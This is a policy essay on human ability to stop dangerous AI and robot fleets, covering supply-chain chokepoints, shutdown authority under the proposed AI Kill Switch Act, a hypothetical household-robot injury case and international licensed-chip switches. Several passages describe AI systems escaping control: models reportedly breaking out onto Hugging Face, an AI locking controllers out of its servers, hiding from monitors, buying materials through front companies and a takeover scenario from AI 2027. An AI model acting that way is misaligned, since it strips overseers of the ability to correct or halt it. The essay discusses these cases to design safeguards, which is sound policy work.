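Chip factories and mineral refineries use large amounts of water, and cutting off their supply would probably halt them within days. The effect on AI would take years, because chips already in use would keep working. Car and phone makers, who have no connection to the dangerous AI, would run short of chips long before that.

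### When robots run the mines

All these measures assume that people run the mines, refineries, chip factories and waterworks and can refuse to supply an AI. If robots did this work, there might be no people in a position to refuse.

Butler takes this possibility from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project. In its worst outcome, AI systems that no longer need people kill them for being in the way. Butler argues that robots are the part of that story people can still prevent, because an AI with bodies could "replicate in a way we cannot stop". Alt and colleagues start from the benefits of physical AI, which they expect to remove the limits that the supply and cost of human labour place on what people can build. But those limits also slow anyone trying to build a robot army.

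Today's supply chains suggest that a self-sufficient robot industry is some way off. Countries with money and trained engineers expect to need about a decade to reproduce China's magnet industry. Few companies outside China make the necessary furnaces, presses and separation cells, delivery can take several years, and some of the skills can be learned only on the factory floor. An AI would face the same obstacles in making magnets, chips, motors, bearings and the machines that produce them, and it could not hide a project of that size.

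But this evidence comes from human industry, and an AI that did the research and ran the robots might move faster. It might also not need to build anything new. Owners who want to save on wages could automate existing mines and refineries one job at a time, and their output would look the same from outside. People would gradually lose the ability to restrict these supplies, without anyone having decided to give it up.

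The argument overstates the danger in one respect, because people can stop a plant they do not operate. They could cut a fully automated refinery's power line, block its access road or, if its designers were careful, use a shutdown circuit that no AI can override. Robot production also needs all its inputs. If robots could make 99 per cent of their own weight but had to buy their chips, whoever controlled the chips could still stop their numbers from growing once the stock ran out.

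In another respect it is too optimistic, because human staff may not refuse. Mines and refineries sell to whoever pays, and an AI with money could order magnets through an ordinary company. The workers could object only if they knew who the customer was.

The sensible policy is to choose one or two stages that robot makers cannot skip and keep people in control of them. Chip production is the best candidate because very few factories can do it and it is extremely hard to copy. Another candidate is rare-earth refining, which uses harsh chemicals and can leave radioactive waste. RAND's suggested ban on fully autonomous production of hazardous materials might therefore keep people involved in refining anyway.

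Inspectors could check such a policy by asking each plant how long it would keep producing if none of its staff came to work. A plant that would stop within a shift still depends on people. Once a plant can run for several months without its staff, they can no longer stop production by walking out, and the plant needs an off-switch that outsiders can reach.

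## Deciding who may order a shutdown

An off-switch that outsiders can reach is useful only if one of them has the authority to use it. *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide for businesses, argues that whether a company can shut down an AI system matters less than whether it has decided who may do so, when they should, and what happens next. Its example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update.

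Robots can injure people in far less time than that. Each of the companies that build a fleet, supply its AI and run the data centre may also control a different way to stop the robots, so an official has to know which company to call.

### Eight decisions behind a shutdown order

Anyone who writes a shutdown law has to make the eight decisions in the table. The last column shows how the *AI Kill Switch Act* handles them. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026.

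| Decision | Question | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen first? | Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage; interference with a shutdown; hiding from monitors; or loss of control |
| Evidence | How sure must officials be? | The Secretary of Homeland Security "determines" that an incident has occurred; no standard of proof |
| Order | Who may give it? | The Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
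| Execution | Who carries it out? | The company that offers the AI |
| Scope | How much stops? | Anything from one user's access to the whole system, in proportion to the incident |
| Time limit | When does the order lapse? | No rule |
| Appeal | Who can overturn it? | The Secretary, on a petition within 48 hours; a federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days |
| Restart | Who allows it, and on what evidence? | No rule |

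Without a time limit, a shutdown lasts until the Secretary withdraws the order or a court overturns it. A company that takes the full 48 hours to petition may wait another five days for a reply, and its system stays off for the whole week. The petition fails if the company receives no reply within those five days.

If a shutdown order expired after, say, 72 hours, officials would have to justify each extension. But expiry should end only the legal order and leave the AI off, or a dangerous AI could come back on because somebody missed a deadline. Whoever confirms that a restart is safe should work neither for the company nor for the official who gave the order.

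There is little agreement on how much evidence should justify stopping AI. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. According to Goryachev's *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026), OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify an alert. The company is working towards shutdown procedures that need no human decision.

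Waiting half an hour before a shutdown may be reasonable for a model that is writing software. But when robots are already hurting people and can stop safely, waiting will usually do more harm than a false alarm, so the operator should stop them first and investigate afterwards.

### Finding the owner of the right switch

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2026, sort kill switches into intervention levels, ranging from chips and buildings to the software and communications that let an AI act. Each level has at least one intervention owner who can operate its switches.

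A switch at any level can be narrow or broad. An operator can block one address or disconnect many at the network level, and disconnect one chip or a whole data centre at the infrastructure level. The software company Salesforce sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an AI agent or a customer's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The product blocks the credentials the agent needs.

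The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's access may be enough. If an AI agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, people may have to use several broader switches together. Feldgoise and colleagues want whoever issues an order to establish where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked.

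Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can give orders only to the company that offers the AI. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the Act, describes an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. The author regards such scenarios as science fiction, but if one did occur, the developer might be unable to obey a shutdown order. A data centre owned by another company could still cut the power, but the Act gives the Secretary no authority to order it to do so.

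### Which rules reach robots

The AI Kill Switch Act covers robots mainly through the models they use. Its definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously, but only if the system's development used more than $100 million of computing. The company must also offer the system to others, through a hosted service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

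A company that builds robots but rents their AI from another company would probably not qualify. At $20,000 a robot, it would have to sell 25,000 a year to earn $500 million, and those sales may or may not count as revenue from the model. A small model that runs inside the robot would probably fall below the computing threshold. However, the Secretary must update both definitions every year and could expand them to include robot makers.

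Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended. Feldgoise and colleagues mention two other bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Tom Kean in the House.

California's plans also concern models. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch, then revived the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) shows that the order did not itself require a switch but told state agencies to recommend how the law could require one, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works.

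The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. They would require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain its own system. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

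This would go further than SB 53, a 2025 California bill. According to a State Assembly analysis from that year, the bill required developers to make disclosures about their ability to shut a model down, but did not require them to have that ability.

European law deals more with whether the person using a machine can stop it. The safe-state requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to a robot if its AI counts as high-risk. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, applies to robots whatever AI they use. It requires emergency stops on most machinery. Both laws help the person beside the robot, but neither gives an official the power to halt a whole fleet within minutes.

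Military policy gives the decision to the armed forces. The AI principles the US Defense Department adopted in 2020 call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, which would include armed robots. The principles do not apply to civilian machines. Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025) introduces a debate over whether a person should always control armed robots remotely or an AI should carry out a mission by itself once a person has activated it.

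The widely reported switch in China's draft ethics standard for humanoid robots would turn off a robot's emotional mode, according to Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*. It would not stop the robot from moving. China's industry ministry proposed the standard on 2 December 2026 as one of nine mandatory standards for humanoids, with public comments open from 3 to 9 December.

The reported requirements of the ethics standard do not include a motion stop. The planned standard on electrical and mechanical safety would be a more natural place for one. The ethics standard would give each robot a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to the responsible party. That could help an official find the company whose robots need stopping.

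### A home fleet that starts injuring people

Suppose a Texas company has sold 20,000 humanoids to households in twelve states. The robots help older people out of chairs, and they run on a model that a Californian AI developer hosts in another company's data centre. One Saturday morning, after an update, some of the robots begin gripping people too hard. In eight hours they injure 40 people in six states, none fatally.

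Owners can press the buttons on their own robots, and police can enter a home without a warrant to help someone in immediate danger. The robot maker can stop the whole fleet, and would probably do so quickly because each further injury adds to its liability. Legal authority to order a shutdown matters if the maker cannot be reached, refuses, or denies that its robots are at fault.

No US agency has clear power to order an immediate shutdown of every household robot of one make. California could keep Waymo's taxis off freeways because the company needs a state permit, but a household humanoid generally needs no such permit. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the federal regulator can ask a court for temporary relief against an imminently hazardous product. A judge could probably order the maker to send a stop command, but the regulator would first have to gather evidence and reach a judge,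 which could be slow on a weekend.

The model's developer could suspend the robot maker's account without interrupting service to the developer's other customers. If the AI Kill Switch Act were law, the Secretary could order that suspension, but only if the injuries qualified as a covered incident. The robots have not killed ten people, and even at $100,000 each, the 40 injuries would cost $4 million, far below the $100 million threshold.

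The remaining possibility is loss of control, which the Act defines as an AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A robot that squeezes too hard while helping someone up is pursuing the intended goal badly. Officials might argue that it had disobeyed an instruction to grip gently, and the company's lawyers would argue that it had not. California's proposal would let the state step in if the developer refused to act, but the legislature has not yet passed it.

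More people could be injured if the developer stops the model before the maker stops the robots. If one robot in 50 is helping somebody stand or walk, cutting the link would affect 400 people at once, and some robots might freeze while holding them. The maker should therefore tell the robots to let go safely and sit down before the developer suspends the account. An order that only required the developer to "stop inference" (stop running the model) would leave out the maker's instruction to the robots.

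The federal regulator could ask the court to halt sales and order a recall. State attorneys general could also sue under their own consumer-protection laws, but each suit would mainly protect people in one state. A company that fought every case might face lawsuits in six states while still selling robots in the others. A recall takes weeks and would not by itself stop a robot already in someone's home.

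The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident, while California's advisers recommend 48 hours. Both deadlines are adequate for studying an incident but much too long for stopping one. If nobody stopped them, robots injuring five people an hour would injure 240 people in 48 hours and 1,800 in 15 days.

No official can order a large fleet of household robots to stop within minutes. States could create that authority by requiring a permit for any company that keeps remote control of such a fleet. The permit could require a tested fleet-wide stop and a telephone line staffed at all hours, as California's rules for driverless cars do. It could also require the regulator's approval before the fleet restarts.

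### The case for government power

A company knows the most about how its own AI works, but it loses money when it shuts that AI down. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" for stopping rogue models, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Moran presents the Act as a way for people to keep control of a technology that should continue to advance.

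Companies may also notice a problem too late. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and operated unchecked on the internet for four days. A fleet of robots could do a lot of harm in that time.

An emergency may involve several companies. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI controls, points out that a developer who sees a serious problem in a competitor's system might need days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. A regulator might also need to stop several companies' systems at once. In the home-fleet case, the robot maker and the model's developer might each blame the other and wait. An official with authority over both could stop the robots before anyone settled who was responsible.

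Voluntary promises do not fully solve this problem. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) reports that the largest AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But a company can interpret or abandon a voluntary commitment when keeping it would be most expensive.

### Objections and possible safeguards

Klaassen and Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026) that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The home-fleet case supports their warning, since officials could reasonably disagree about whether 40 injuries amount to a loss of control.

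The wording is also unclear about whether the Secretary can act to prevent harm. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over AI that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the Act's text, the Secretary can give an order only after an incident, although hiding from a monitor counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt.

Legislators could make the trigger clearer by requiring less evidence for milder interventions. For instance, five hospital admissions linked to the same robot software within a day could justify pausing that fleet for 24 hours. Shutting down a model for all its users would require much stronger evidence. Injuries are easier to count than an AI's unintended goals, so this part of the law may be easier to write for robots than for chatbots.

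Officials could also use a shutdown power against a company they dislike. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal standard for using it.

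TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes how the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously used against foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

Both cases are good reasons for distrust, but neither depended on a kill-switch law. Without one, officials could still use export controls and procurement rules. A law with a clear trigger, a short time limit and quick court review could be safer, but only if officials had to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act does not make its procedure exclusive, so the Commerce Department could still choose export controls. The Secretary must consult other officials but does not need their agreement. Requiring a second signature from someone the president cannot easily dismiss would be a stronger protection.

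A shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, and it is more serious for someone who needs a robot's help to get out of bed. The Act tells the Secretary to consider measures such as moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the AI. In the home-fleet case, restoring the pre-update software might solve the problem within hours. The robot maker should also keep a list of customers with no other carer, so someone can visit them while the robots are off.

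Jurisdiction is harder to settle. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states have a moral duty to protect people if Congress does not act. But if six states gave different orders to the same fleet, the maker might have to follow the strictest one everywhere or run different software in each state. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would originally have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a later summary, the bill would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law does.

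A sensible division of authority would let any affected state stop the robots within its borders for a short time while a federal official decided whether to extend the stop to the whole country. The robot maker would need software that can stop robots by location. State and federal governments could do little about a model running abroad except block access to it, and TechRound notes that a published model may already be beyond their control.

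A frightening incident can also lead legislators to write the wrong law. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the lesson of the Hugging Face breach is less that AI went rogue than that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. The Act partly supports this argument, because it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began in such a test. Congress could close that gap by covering any test that affects systems outside the test. For robots, the equivalent would be a test in which a machine leaves the test area or injures a bystander.

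### Who would hold an international off-switch

If a dangerous model runs in several countries, no single government can order it shut down everywhere. ControlAI suggests an international kill switch that a world leader could call on after seeing evidence of a dangerous system. Barnett and colleagues list some technical parts a coordinated halt might need, such as switches in AI chips and agreed levels of AI capability that would trigger a response.

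One way to build such a switch is to make chips that need permission to run, which is in effect a loss-of-signal stop for computing. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would not work without a valid operating licence. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar proposal, in which a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence and a chip could disable itself if someone tampered with it.

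Whoever controlled the licences would have enormous power. If that were the US government, other countries would have good reason to avoid American chips. A treaty organisation would be more acceptable, but its members would have to agree on how many of them it would take to order a stop.

Suppose five governments each hold a key. Each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a justified shutdown and a 10 per cent chance of supporting an unjustified one. If they decide independently, the results are:

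| Governments needed to order a stop | Chance that a justified stop goes ahead | Chance that an unjustified stop goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 94% | 0.9% |
| Any one | 99.97% | 41% |

Requiring any three of the five governments to agree seems the best compromise, although allies tend to vote together, which makes the real chances less favourable. The design of the chips can also reverse the voting rule. If all five governments have to sign each licence renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign, even under a treaty that seemed to require unanimity for a shutdown.

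Governments share some common ground on the danger. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the 2025 update of China's AI Safety Governance Framework made preventing loss of control a governing principle and called for more agreement on tackling the risk together. This falls far short of letting foreign governments switch off Chinese data centres. A more realistic first step would be a hotline through which one government could ask another to investigate and stop a system, with each keeping control of the switches on its own territory.

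Licensed chips could also go into robots, but a licence that expired while a humanoid was on a staircase could make it fall. The robot should therefore check its licence only when it docks to charge. A robot with a four-hour battery could then keep working for up to four hours after the governments ordered it to stop.
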